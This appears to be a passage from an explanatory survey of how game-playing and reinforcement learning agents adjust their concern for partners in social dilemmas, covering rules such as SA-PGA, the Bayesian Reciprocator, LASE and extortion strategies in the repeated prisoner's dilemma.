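Suppose an agent starts at w = 1 with a step size of 0.1, and its partner always defects. Each round the agent cooperates, it earns 0 and sees an average of 2.5, so w falls by 0.25. After three rounds w is 0.25 and the agent defects. It has lost 3 points compared with defecting from the start.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments showed the same pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma, SA-PGA began at w = 1 against a selfish learner and ended up defecting. In a three-player game where contributions to a common pool are doubled and split equally among all three, SA-PGA agents at first leaned toward contributing, then stopped once they fell behind one or two selfish players. But this withdrawal can be slow. At the step size of 0.001 used in several of the experiments, an agent that kept cooperating with a constant defector would need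 240 rounds for its weight to fall from 1 to 0.4.

The agent doesn't always turn selfish when its partner is selfish. In another game, the pair reached an outcome worth 4 to each player. The agent could have earned 5 by switching, but it kept its full weight on the group because it never fell behind its partner.

#### Two flaws

When both players defect, each earns 1, so the agent's payoff equals the average and its weight w stays at 0.25 for as long as they keep defecting. If a considerate newcomer replaces the selfish partner, the agent will defect against it too.

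The problem is clearer when the newcomer uses the same rule. Suppose it starts at w = 1, the step size is again 0.1, and each player chooses the better reply to the other's last move. The newcomer cooperates and falls behind, so its weight drops by 0.25 a round while the agent's rises by 0.25. After three rounds they have exchanged weights, and the newcomer exploits the agent. They could take turns exploiting each other indefinitely, each earning an average of 2.5 points a round, whereas steady cooperation would earn them 3 each.

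This agent also responds to unequal luck as if it were exploitation. Suppose two agents at w = 0.85 are cooperating, and one receives an extra point each round from an unrelated source. The other now earns half a point less than their average each round. With a step size of 0.1, its weight falls to 0.75 in two rounds, and it starts to defect on a partner that has kept cooperating.

Zhang and colleagues' own analysis includes such a case, a coordination game in which both players want to choose the same action but one may gain more from the action they settle on. They prove that the weight of the player who gains more goes to 1 and the other's goes to 0, although neither has taken anything from the other.

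The agents in Collins (2025), *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, have the same difficulty in a more extreme form. Each has a baseline SVO but departs from it depending on its results in recent rounds of a negotiation game. Poor results make it more likely to act spitefully, and good results make it more likely to avoid inequality. Populations of these agents had less unequal outcomes than populations of agents that kept to their baselines. But the agents meet random opponents, so an agent that did badly in one round may then act spitefully toward an opponent that had no part in that result.

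### Care about partners that care in the same way

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, propose an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It cares about its partner only to the extent that it believes its partner is a Bayesian Reciprocator too:

weighted reward = own reward + (belief that the partner uses this same formula) × partner's reward

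The belief is a probability, so the agent's attitude is always between 0 and 1. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that its partner is a reciprocator and divides the remaining 0.5 equally among the other types it considers. The simplest of these are a selfish player and an altruist, which has an attitude of 1 toward everyone.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate the rule with two players, Alice and Bob, who take turns. On each turn, a player either keeps or gives, and giving takes 1 point from the giver and adds 3 to the other player. Giving is worthwhile when the giver's attitude is above 1/3, so a reciprocator with a belief of 0.5 gives. The table shows what Bob, a reciprocator, believes about Alice after one move, assuming that players choose the wrong action 5% of the time.

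| What happened | Alice is a reciprocator | Alice is selfish | Alice is an altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice moves first and gives | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Alice moves first and keeps | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Bob keeps, then Alice keeps | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Bob keeps, then Alice gives | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

The second and third rows show why Bob has to consider what Alice believes about him. She keeps in both, but if Bob has just kept, a reciprocator in her place would think he was probably selfish and would keep too. Bob therefore doesn't hold it against her. An agent that looked only at her move would mistake justified retaliation for selfishness.

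In the last row, Alice gives to someone who has just refused to give. A reciprocator would do that only by mistake, so Bob concludes that she is an altruist. His attitude toward her falls to 0.09 and he stops giving. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, a parochial cooperator. It will exploit an agent it recognises as an altruist, and any agent with a high fixed weight is an altruist in this sense.

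Bob's attitude depends on Alice's type, which doesn't change when his attitude does. The formula therefore doesn't recreate the loop in Damer and Gini's rule, even though it refers to itself.

Beliefs create a separate loop, because to interpret Alice's move, Bob has to know what she believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Cutting the chain off after a few levels gives unstable results, and the number of models to track grows exponentially with each added level. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by assuming that both players know they have seen the same moves. Bob can then work out Alice's beliefs as an outside observer of those moves would, and Alice can do the same for him. The method depends on that assumption, since a move that one player misread would leave them with different beliefs and no way to notice.

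Bob also becomes more forgiving as he gets to know Alice. If he is 99% sure that she is a reciprocator and thinks there is a 1% chance that she is selfish, one unexplained refusal lowers his belief that she is a reciprocator only to 84%, and he keeps giving. The same refusal at the start lowers it from 50% to 9%.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the starting belief would have to be higher, because an agent with an attitude of 0.5 would defect against a partner it expected to cooperate. A starting belief above 0.67 would let two reciprocators cooperate from the start, but a reciprocator would also give more to a selfish partner at first.

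### The same partners under each rule

The table shows each agent's final attitude and resulting move in the standard prisoner's dilemma if it judges its partner correctly. Levine's agent has a baseline of 0.7 and λ = 1, Zhang and colleagues' agent starts at w = 0.85, and the Bayesian Reciprocator's starting belief is above 0.67.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With a selfish partner | With a partner that always cooperates (a = 1) |
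|---|---|---|---|
| Damer and Gini | 1, cooperates | 0.1, defects | 1, cooperates |
| Levine | 0.7, cooperates | 0.35, cooperates | 0.85, cooperates |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 0.74, cooperates | below 0.25, defects | 0.74 or more, cooperates |
| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | near 1, cooperates | near 0, defects | near 0, defects |

Rules that otherwise look equally safe differ in the last column. A designer who expects the agent to meet generous people, or simpler machines with fixed weights, would have to reject the Bayesian Reciprocator or accept that it will take advantage of them. Damer and Gini's agent treats these partners well, but it needs an accurate estimate of their attitude, and the prisoner's dilemma provides little evidence for one. Zhang and colleagues' agent needs only the payoffs, so it is the easiest of the four to build. It would be a reasonable choice where the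 players' circumstances are similar enough that a difference in earnings usually means one is exploiting the other.

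## How do deep reinforcement learning agents learn to care conditionally?

Most rules in the previous section suit games with only a few moves. In a game with a map and several players, an agent must also learn which of its partners' actions help it. Deep reinforcement learning agents do this with neural networks, which estimate from experience how much reward is likely to follow from a situation and a set of moves.

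The goal is still robustness against exploitation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines an agent as robust if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. Researchers have pursued this by having agents pay partners for unexpected help, by hiding from agents during training how much they care about each other, and by rewarding agents for returning good or harm.

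### LASE: paying for unexpected help

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, introduced an algorithm called LASE. At every step, a LASE agent gives each other player a share of the reward it has just earned. The share depends on how much better that player's action was for the agent than the action it expected:

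share for player j = (value of j's action − expected value of j's action) / [(N − 1) × (best value − worst value)]

N is the number of players. The "value" of an action is the agent's estimate of its own future reward if j takes that action and everyone else does what they actually did. To get the expected value, the agent averages the values of all of j's possible actions, weighting each by how likely it thinks j was to take that action.

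Suppose four players are in Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. An agent estimates that it will earn 10 points if another player cleans, 6 if that player stands still and 4 if that player picks an apple. It estimates the probabilities of these actions at 20%, 30% and 50%, so the expected value is 5.8. If the player cleans, its share is (10 − 5.8) / (3 × 6) = 0.23, so the agent gives that player 23% of its own reward for that step. If the player picks an apple, the formula gives a negative share, which would mean taking reward from the player, so LASE sets the share to zero.

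The denominator limits each share to 1/(N − 1), which is a third with four players, so the gifts never total more than the agent has. The agent keeps the rest.

The formula gives a larger share when the player's action is more helpful or less expected. If the agent had been 90% sure that the player would clean, and thought the other two actions equally likely, the expected value would have been 9.5 and the share only 0.03.

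### How the agent predicts what others will do

Players in these games see only part of the map, so a LASE agent has to estimate what another player sees. One network estimates that player's view from the agent's own view and the other player's identity. A second network, trained on the agent's own experience of earning reward, then gives the probability that the agent itself would take each action if it had that view. The agent improves the estimated view by comparing the predicted action with the one the other player took.

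To see how much the predictions matter, Kong and colleagues replaced them with equal probabilities for every action. Groups earned nearly as much as before, but the average share they gave away rose from 0.35 to 0.46 in Cleanup and from 0.22 to 0.34 in Coins. The main benefit of prediction seems to be that the agent gives away less for the same cooperation.

### LASE in the prisoner's dilemma

Kong and colleagues show that the formula simplifies in a two-player dilemma. A player that defects gets none of its partner's reward, and a player that cooperates gets a share of 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability that it would cooperate. If the predictions are accurate, a player that cooperates half of the time receives 25% of its partner's reward on average, one that cooperates 90% of the time receives 9%, and one that always cooperates receives none.

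These gifts can lead two LASE agents out of mutual defection. With the standard payoffs, if neither player is expected to cooperate but one does, its partner earns 5 and gives all 5 to the cooperator, who would have earned 1 by defecting. If both are certain to cooperate, neither gives anything, and a player who defects earns 5 instead of 3. Under the learning rule in the study, cooperating is worth 4 − 6p more than defecting when both players cooperate with probability p. The pair therefore settles at p = 2/3, where each player earns about 2.56 points per round, less than the 3 from full cooperation.

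The experiment used a milder dilemma, with payoffs T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2. In this game, a fixed weight of 0.15 would be enough to make an agent cooperate with anyone. The same calculation gives a cooperation probability of p = 0.83, and the trained agents did somewhat better, at about 0.93 each. Ordinary selfish learners ended up defecting on each other. The 0.93 rate is good evidence that gifts can support cooperation, but LASE agents would probably cooperate less in a harsher dilemma.

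### Who cleans, and who gets paid

Kong and colleagues also trained groups in four grid games, with five training runs per method. In a stag hunt and a snowdrift game, LASE groups earned close to the maximum. In Cleanup, one of the four agents did all the cleaning and collected no apples. The other three collected apples and gave that agent the largest gifts.

Agents trained on the group's total reward, the usual comparison, earned more than LASE in Cleanup, but two of the four got nothing. On a scale where 1 means equal earnings, the LASE group scored 0.80 and the group-reward agents 0.50. Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021) found the same tendency in other games in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. Agents that care only about the total may concentrate all the reward in one agent, since the total doesn't depend on who receives it.

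Equality scores mean little without the corresponding rewards. In Cleanup, purely selfish learners scored 0.82 for equality, slightly higher than LASE, because they earned almost nothing, which left little reward to be distributed unequally.

LASE's score also includes the gifts. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, object that the agents who clean never earn the task's own reward. In their method, each agent computes one policy change that would raise its own return and another that would raise the group's average return. If the two conflict, the agent uses the change that would raise whichever return is currently lower, after removing the part that would hurt the other. In four-player Cleanup, equality in apples alone was 0.78 with this method and 0.44 with group reward, while the group's average return was about the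 same.

This is a fair criticism of how to measure equality, but the method doesn't replace LASE. It guarantees equal returns only if everyone uses it, and it needs access to everyone's rewards. Like SA-PGA in the previous section, it responds to a gap in earnings rather than to what a partner did.

### LASE with partners that don't use it

Two experiments put a LASE agent among different players. In the first, its three companions in Cleanup followed scripts. One always cleaned, one always went for apples and one acted at random. The agent gave the most to the cleaner, less to the random player and the least to the apple-picker. The cleaner's large share is slightly surprising, because the formula assigns little reward to predictable help. Presumably the agent's predictions never became accurate enough for its gifts to the cleaner to disappear.

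In the second experiment, Kong and colleagues placed either a LASE agent or a group-reward agent with three selfish learners. Both agents raised the group's total to a similar level. The group-reward agent did this by cleaning all the waste itself, and it earned nothing. The LASE agent's gifts led one selfish learner to clean, so the LASE agent and the other two could collect apples.

That is the study's clearest demonstration of the difference between fixed and conditional consideration. However, the selfish learner that cleaned may not have been well rewarded, because it could receive at most a third of the LASE agent's reward and got nothing from the other two learners.

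The partners in these tests were scripted agents, selfish agents or copies of LASE. None had trained to exploit weaknesses in its formula, so the results show that LASE can handle ordinary free riders but not how it would fare against a partner that had.

### A gift is not a weight

A weight d changes only an agent's own objective, so its partner's reward and reason to defect stay the same. A gift moves reward from one player to another, so it can give even a selfish partner a reason to cooperate.

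A LASE agent also has different motives, because it maximises what it keeps plus what others give it, and a partner's gains don't count towards that sum. Against a selfish partner in the prisoner's dilemma, it earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it learns to defect. It would also learn to defect on a partner that always cooperates but never gives gifts, since a reward of 5 leaves it with more than a reward of 3 after it gives away the same share of either. LASE therefore protects the agent well, but doesn't give it the concern for others that social value orientation measures.

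Gifts also need a partner that learns from them. In a simulation, the designer can easily arrange this by adding the gift to the partner's reward. Outside a simulation, the players would need something transferable that both value, such as money.

Fines have the same requirement. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gifts with punishment. Each agent trains a network to identify which of another player's actions would hurt the agent most. If the player takes one of these actions, the agent gives up some of its own reward to fine the player, with larger fines for more harmful actions. It punishes every defection at first, then less often if earlier punishments haven't reduced the partner's defections.

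In a game where five players can each put 1 point into a pool, which is tripled and split equally, contributing returns 0.6 points to the contributor, a loss of 0.4. If the four other players each fine anyone who doesn't contribute, each fine has to exceed 0.1 to outweigh that loss. In simulations, full cooperation required fines of at least 0.3, or 0.2 if punishers lost few points by fining others.

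In Coins, pairs of these agents earned 24.6 points together, but almost nothing without the network that recognises harmful actions. Keeping the probability of punishment fixed throughout barely changed the total. However, the total leaves out what agents give up to punish, and the agents were playing copies of themselves, which respond to fines. Lowering that probability should matter more with a partner that ignores fines.

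### Learning reciprocity by not knowing who is a friend

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020), agents learn how to respond to partners from the way they train, rather than from a formula given to them.

At the start of each training episode, the program divides the players into random groups and draws random weights for how much each player shares in its group's rewards. Each player sees only a noisy version of these weights, and the amount of noise differs between players. At test time, the program removes the sharing and the noise, so the agents play the original game for their own reward.

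In the two-player prisoner's dilemma that Baker used, T is 4, R is 2, P is 0 and S is −2. Both thresholds from the earlier section are therefore 1/3, so an agent with a larger weight would rather cooperate whatever its partner does. The two players share no reward in half of the episodes. In the other half, each has a three in four chance of a weight above 1/3. A player that can't see the weights clearly doesn't know which situation it is in, but it can infer something from its partner's moves. If the partner cooperates, the two probably share reward and cooperating in return is likely to be the better choice, while if the partner defects, they probably don't share reward.

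This habit persisted in the test without shared rewards, even though the reason for it was gone. Agents trained this way cooperated with copies of themselves, while agents trained selfishly defected. The cooperating agents also defected more often against a script that always defects than against one that always cooperates. They acted as conditional cooperators even though their weight was zero during the test. The reciprocity they learned is in their policy, and a designer has no number to read or adjust.

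Baker removed parts of the training to find out which ones mattered:

| Training | Result in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| Each player has its own noise and its own noise level | Cooperates with copies, defects on defectors |
| Players have separate noise but the same noise level | Cooperates with copies, but often also with defectors |
| All players see the same noisy weights | Always defects |
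| Partners share rewards equally, with no noise | Reciprocity never appears |

Occasionally training against older versions of the agents also made reciprocity much more stable. Agents seem to need private uncertainty about each other, since a player can't learn anything from a partner that has exactly the same information.

The agents can also learn from watching others. Baker had three players take turns in pairs, with one sitting out until the last round. That player had never met its opponent, but it defected more often if the opponent had defected on others. The agents responded to reputation less reliably in a harder test, in which they had to distinguish a partner they knew from a defector.

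Agents that reciprocate with some players can be hostile to others. In Oasis, a survival game with enough food for two of three players, two agents formed a team and kept the third away from the food, and the third suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. The group had fewer deaths and more reward overall than selfish agents, but partly at the expense of one member.

The method also raised total reward in Cleanup and Harvest. The noise was unimportant there, and varying the weights from episode to episode was enough, so these results are weaker evidence about reciprocity than those from the prisoner's dilemma.

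### Returning a partner's influence

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, reward their agents, called Reciprocators, directly for returning good and harm, without putting any weight on the partner's reward.

A Reciprocator measures influence much as LASE does, by comparing the expected reward after a partner's action with the average over the actions the partner might have taken. It also measures its own influence on the partner in the same way. It keeps a running balance of the two:

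new balance = old balance + partner's influence on the agent − agent's influence on the partner

bonus for the agent = old balance × agent's influence on the partner now

If the balance is positive, the agent earns a bonus for helping. If it is negative, it earns one for doing harm.

In this example, a Reciprocator and its partner play the standard prisoner's dilemma, only immediate payoffs count, and each player is expected to cooperate half of the time. The Reciprocator cooperates and its partner defects. The Reciprocator gets 0 instead of the expected 1.5, so the partner's influence on it is −1.5. The partner gets 5 instead of the expected 3, so the Reciprocator's influence on the partner is +2. The balance is now −1.5 − 2 = −3.5.

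If the partner defects again, the Reciprocator can defect too, cutting the partner's payoff to 1, an influence of −2. This earns it a bonus of −3.5 × −2 = 7, while cooperating would bring a penalty of 7. The players hurt each other equally in this round, so the balance remains −3.5. If the partner cooperates in the next round while the Reciprocator is still defecting, the partner's influence is +2 and the Reciprocator's is −1.5, which raises the balance by 3.5 to zero.

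Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where two selfish learners end up with about −2 points each and mutual cooperation gives each player −1. When a Reciprocator played a selfish learner, the Reciprocator got −1.03 and the selfish learner got −1.06, so the Reciprocator taught its partner to cooperate while giving up almost no points itself.

The hardest opponent was a method that learns, over thousands of training runs, to steer other learners. It scored −0.65 against a selfish learner, which scored −1.88, but only −0.98 against a Reciprocator, which scored −1.06. A Reciprocator can therefore still lose narrowly to a more sophisticated partner. This is a stronger test of exploitation than LASE faced.

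In longer runs against a selfish learner, the Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell. Zhou and colleagues explain that the partner's influence falls toward zero as it becomes predictable to the Reciprocator. The bonus fades, and the Reciprocator begins to exploit its partner. The partner then defects more, which makes its actions informative again, and cooperation recovers.

LASE has the same underlying problem. Both methods compare a partner's behaviour with what they expect, so steady kindness eventually counts for little. A Reciprocator delays this by updating its expectations from a store of past episodes, which also makes it harder for a partner to manipulate those expectations by briefly changing its behaviour.

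### What agents have to see

The methods differ a great deal in how much an agent must know about the others:

| Method | Needs others' rewards? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| LASE | No | Others' actions and a way to give reward |
| Tang and colleagues | No | Others' actions and a way to impose fines |
| Kim and Sycara | Yes | Everyone using the same method |
| Baker | Only to mix rewards in training | Others' moves |
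| Reciprocators | Yes | The full state of the game and everyone's actions |

Others' rewards are the hardest of these to obtain outside a simulation, since nobody can see how rewarding an experience is for someone else. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), agents estimate them. During training, each agent sees what the others observe and do, but not what they earn. It learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then uses the same predictor to estimate the other players' rewards. An agent that has earned 10 points by reaching a door can infer that another player who reaches it has probably earned 10 points too.

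In five-player Cleanup, agents that used estimated rewards collected about as many apples as agents that saw the real rewards, and the best version shared them much more evenly. The most productive group that saw real rewards collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest member got none. The best version with estimates, which used an aversion to inequality, collected about 12% fewer apples, and each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

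An aversion to inequality could work worse when it was based on real rewards. An agent that has just eaten an apple looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though more apples are about to grow for both. Agents that strongly disliked being ahead therefore stopped eating altogether. Mohamed and colleagues avoided this by also estimating what each player was likely to earn next.

The estimates worked less well in Harvest, where agents using real rewards instead produced more. When agents could see only part of the map, estimating future earnings misled the inequality-averse ones, and their cooperation collapsed. The approach also assumes that others value things as the agent does, so if two of the five players valued apples twice as much, the others had no way to tell.

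Limited sight affects LASE too. In Coins, its shares averaged 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.19. Giving the agent its partner's real view reduced the standard deviation to 0.05 and the average to 0.19, so most of the variation came from guessing what the partner could see.

Agents cannot observe some of the help they receive, however good their estimates are. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of a neighbour who leaves a parking space free, which benefits you even if you never see the neighbour decide not to take it. A LASE agent could not credit such a neighbour, because its formula starts from an observed action.

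Because Mohamed and colleagues' agents have fixed preferences, estimating rewards doesn't protect them from a selfish partner. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar estimate with a conditional response. Its agent learns the value of each pair of moves to itself, then swaps the players' places to estimate the value to its partner. It trains one policy on its own value plus a multiple of the partner's, and another on its own value minus a multiple of the partner's.

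In the terms used earlier, the agent has one policy with a positive attitude and one with a negative attitude. In a single round of the standard prisoner's dilemma, an attitude of 1 is above both thresholds, so the positive policy cooperates even with a defector. With an attitude of −1, cooperating with a defector is worth 0 − 5 = −5 and defecting is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so the negative policy defects. The agent switches between the two policies according to how it predicts its partner will respond, an idea that Morri and colleagues adapt from Lerer and Peysakhovich.

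A single agent of this kind led standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected, even while both were still learning. Swapping places works only if the players have the same moves and rank the outcomes in the same way, although the sizes of their payoffs can differ. The method is also limited to two players, where it is always clear who defected.

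## Can a selfish partner fool an adaptive agent, and can a well-meaning one be misread?

An adaptive agent's safety is limited by how accurately it estimates its partner's social value orientation. A selfish partner can raise the estimate by acting kinder than it is, and a considerate partner can lower it by making a mistake or having no way to help. Making the agent harder to fool usually also makes it quicker to give up on partners that deserve trust.

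### Why the agent can't simply ask

Players could most easily learn each other's attitudes by announcing them before they move, but these announcements are worthless as evidence because every selfish player has a reason to claim kindness. In 2008, Damer and Gini simulated 1,000 random games in which an indifferent player (attitude 0) announced a false attitude to an opponent that believed it. Claiming any positive attitude raised the liar's score and lowered the believer's.

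Guessing a partner's attitude works no better. When both players assumed that the other was indifferent, cooperation became impossible, because neither gained from the other's kindness. The agent has to infer its partner's attitude from behavior, but small random errors in the estimate left most of the gains from cooperation intact. Larger errors steadily reduced them.

A partner's actions are better evidence of its motives than its words because a kind move means giving up points. A selfish partner will still make that move if it expects to earn more in return.

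### How many defections a partner can get away with

Suppose the agent keeps cooperating in the standard prisoner's dilemma as long as its partner has cooperated in at least a share q of rounds. A selfish partner that has worked out q cooperates exactly that often. Both players get 3 in those rounds, and in the rest the partner gets 5 and the agent 0:

partner's average = 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q

agent's average = 3q

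At q = 0.6, the partner earns 3.8 a round and the agent 1.8. At any q below 1, the partner earns more than the 3 it would get from steady cooperation. The agent still earns more than the 1 point it would get from mutual defection as long as q is above a third, so the exploitation is only partial. A selfish agent would have earned less with this partner, but the considerate agent gets under a third of the joint total.

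The order of the moves doesn't affect the averages. Six cooperative rounds followed by four defections also give 3.8 and 1.8. A partner can therefore build up a good record and then exploit it. The Bayesian Reciprocator of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues could be exploited this way, because it keeps giving after one unexplained refusal from a partner it is 99% sure of.

### Extortion

A partner can get a similar result without knowing the agent's rule. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that fix how the two players' gains relate, whatever the other player does. *The Evolution of Extortion* (2012) describes the extortionate ones as guaranteeing the player a surplus that exceeds the other's by a fixed percentage. The strategy needs to remember only the last round. This one gives the extortioner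 three times the other player's gain:

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 85% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 50% |
| Only the other player cooperated | 27% |
| Both defected | 0% |

Over many rounds,

extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (other player's average − 1)

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection. The other player can raise its own average only by raising the extortioner's three times as much, and it earns the most by always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates 64% of the time (q = 0.64), so by the previous calculation the other player averages 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. As the extortioner demands a larger multiple, q falls toward a third and the other player's average falls toward 1, where it has no reason to cooperate.

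Press and Dyson simulated a player that changed its strategy in small steps to raise its own score against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5. In every run, the player ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), agents trained with a method called M-FOS discovered extortion on their own.

Even a selfish learner gives in to an extortioner, so giving in does not depend on concern for the partner. Because the two players' average payoffs rise together, a learner that maximises its long-run reward does best by cooperating, whatever weight from 0 to 1 it puts on the partner's payoff. It would refuse only if that weight were below −1/3, because the extortioner loses 3 points for each point the learner gives up by refusing. Several adaptive rules keep the weight from falling below zero to prevent pointless revenge, which also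 rules out this refusal.

Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, with the extortioner as the proposer. Refusing makes sense if the extortioner may respond by lowering its demand. If its strategy is fixed, refusing only hurts both players.

#### People and programs that refuse

Many people do refuse to give in to extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a program, without being told what they were playing. Some programs were extortionate, while others were generous, letting the student earn at least as much as the program. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortioners and 67.7% with the generous programs. Each type of extortioner outscored its human partners on average, but generous programs earned over 18% more than extortioners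 did. Against the harsher extortioner, cooperating 10% less cost the student about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found that people give in to extortion under some conditions. When players knew they faced a computer and had 500 rounds to learn, extortion earned 2.94 a round and generosity 2.26. Extortion had no such advantage when players had only 60 rounds or didn't know they faced a computer. An artificial learner resembles the people who gave in, because it usually trains for many rounds and has no resentment unless its designer builds it in.

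A designer can instead give the agent a strategy that makes extortion unprofitable. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call such strategies unbending. One is a generous strategy that keeps the agent twice as far below 3 points as its partner. An extortioner that demands three times the agent's gain then earns 2.2 points a round, but would earn 3 by asking for an equal split. The agent earns 1.4 while the extortioner persists, about half a point less than if it gave in. The designer accepts this loss in the hope that the partner will notice and adjust.

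In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortioners who received a bonus for coming out ahead kept extorting even when their partners withheld cooperation. Having more power also helps extortioners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, stronger players earned 27.1 cents if they extorted and 22.1 if they didn't, while their weaker partners earned 16.1 cents when extorted and 22.1 otherwise. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort in many settings but succeed only where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other settings, their attempts ended cooperation.

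### What strictness costs when moves go wrong

An agent could prevent partial exploitation by setting q at 1, so that a single defection ends its cooperation. That works only if partners never defect by accident. If a considerate partner defects by accident in 5% of rounds, the chance of ten rounds without a defection is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Of all ten-round windows, about 40% contain at least one defection and 8.6% contain at least two.

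The table shows the trade-off for an agent that judges its partner on the last ten rounds. The last two columns assume a selfish partner uses its whole allowance and never slips by accident.

| Defections allowed in ten rounds | Chance of rejecting a considerate partner | Selfish partner's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 8.6% | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 3.4 | 2.4 |
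| 4 | under 0.01% | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Errors add up over repeated judgments, even if the agent allows two defections per block, which looks like a good compromise. Over 100 rounds, judged in ten separate blocks, such an agent has an 11% chance of rejecting a considerate partner at least once. An agent that allows only one defection per block has a 59% chance.

Runs of accidents are also more common than they seem. *Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program for a tournament in which 10% of moves went wrong. A game of 200 rounds had an 84% chance of containing two accidents in a row and a 16% chance of containing three. The program builds a model of how the other player behaves. When a move contradicts the model, the program treats it as an accident while waiting a few rounds to see whether the change lasts. The best version came third of 165 entries, behind two programs whose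 designers had entered other programs to give them points.

Much of the difficulty disappears if players can see what their partner meant to do. In *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015), people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which one move in eight went wrong. When the computer also showed each player the partner's intended move, cooperation rose to the level seen in games without errors, and more than two thirds of players used strategies that ignored the actual outcome. However, the computer reported these intentions truthfully. If partners reported their own, a selfish one could call every defection an accident, and the agent would again have to judge announcements.

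### Kindness that lasts while it pays

A selfish partner may also cooperate in every round, because it would lose the agent's future cooperation by defecting. Damer and Gini argue that a self-interested player should make a sacrifice when it expects the other player to return the favor and both to end up better off. While the partner cooperates, the agent earns 3 points a round, the same as it would with a partner that cared about it. If the designer wants only the points, the partner's motive doesn't matter in those rounds.

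A partner's motive matters once conditions change. If the agent stops cooperating for good after one defection, a selfish partner that defects now gains 2 points (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). It therefore has no reason to defect until the game is almost over. But if the current round's stakes are k times the usual ones and n rounds remain after it, defecting gains 2k and costs 2n, so the partner defects when k is larger than n. With 20 rounds left, it would defect only if the current round were worth more than 20 times the usual amount. A partner with a weight above 0.4 would cooperate in that round too, however high the stakes. Until such a round comes up, the two partners have identical records, so no estimator could tell them apart.

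Mistaking self-interest for care can also end the cooperation. The selfish partner cooperates because it expects the agent to retaliate. If the agent takes an unbroken record of cooperation as proof of a high weight and raises its own weight to match, it passes the tolerance threshold of 0.2, above which it prefers to cooperate even with a defector. The partner can then defect without retaliation until the agent's estimate of its weight falls. To keep such a partner cooperating, the agent has to make its own cooperation depend on the partner's conduct, even when it is confident about the partner's character.

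Selfish partners don't reliably learn that cooperating benefits them. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) cites several studies in which learning agents often failed to reach cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *AI Finds A Way* describes an exception, a method called LOLA whose agents consider how their moves change what the opponent learns. These agents arrived at tit-for-tat on their own.

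### Unable or unwilling

A partner that can't help produces the same bad outcome for the agent as one that won't. Suppose the agent thinks its partner is equally likely to be selfish, and always defect, or considerate, and cooperate 95% of the time. One defection lowers its belief that the partner is considerate from 50% to 4.8%. If the agent instead allows for a considerate partner that can help in only 30% of rounds, the same defection lowers the belief only to 41%, and it takes nine defections in a row to bring it below 5%. An agent that cooperates with a selfish partner through all nine gives up 9 points compared with defecting, instead of 1.

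An agent can judge its partner better if it knows the partner's options, because a refusal is informative only if helping would have required little sacrifice. If the partner would have had to give up 5 points for the agent to gain 3, refusing shows only that its attitude is below 1.67, which is true of almost anyone. A LASE agent, which rewards partners for unexpected help, can misjudge them because it expects others to act as it would in their place. If the other player's cleaning tool is broken, the agent may still expect some cleaning and give that player no reward for picking apples.

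#### Agents with unequal rewards

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, studied what happens when agents judge each other by raw earnings despite having unequal opportunities. In their example, two people face the prisoner's dilemma, but one has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence. If the first prisoner cooperates and the repeat offender defects, the first gets three years and the repeat offender gets five. Someone who compares only the sentences would conclude that the repeat offender was wronged.

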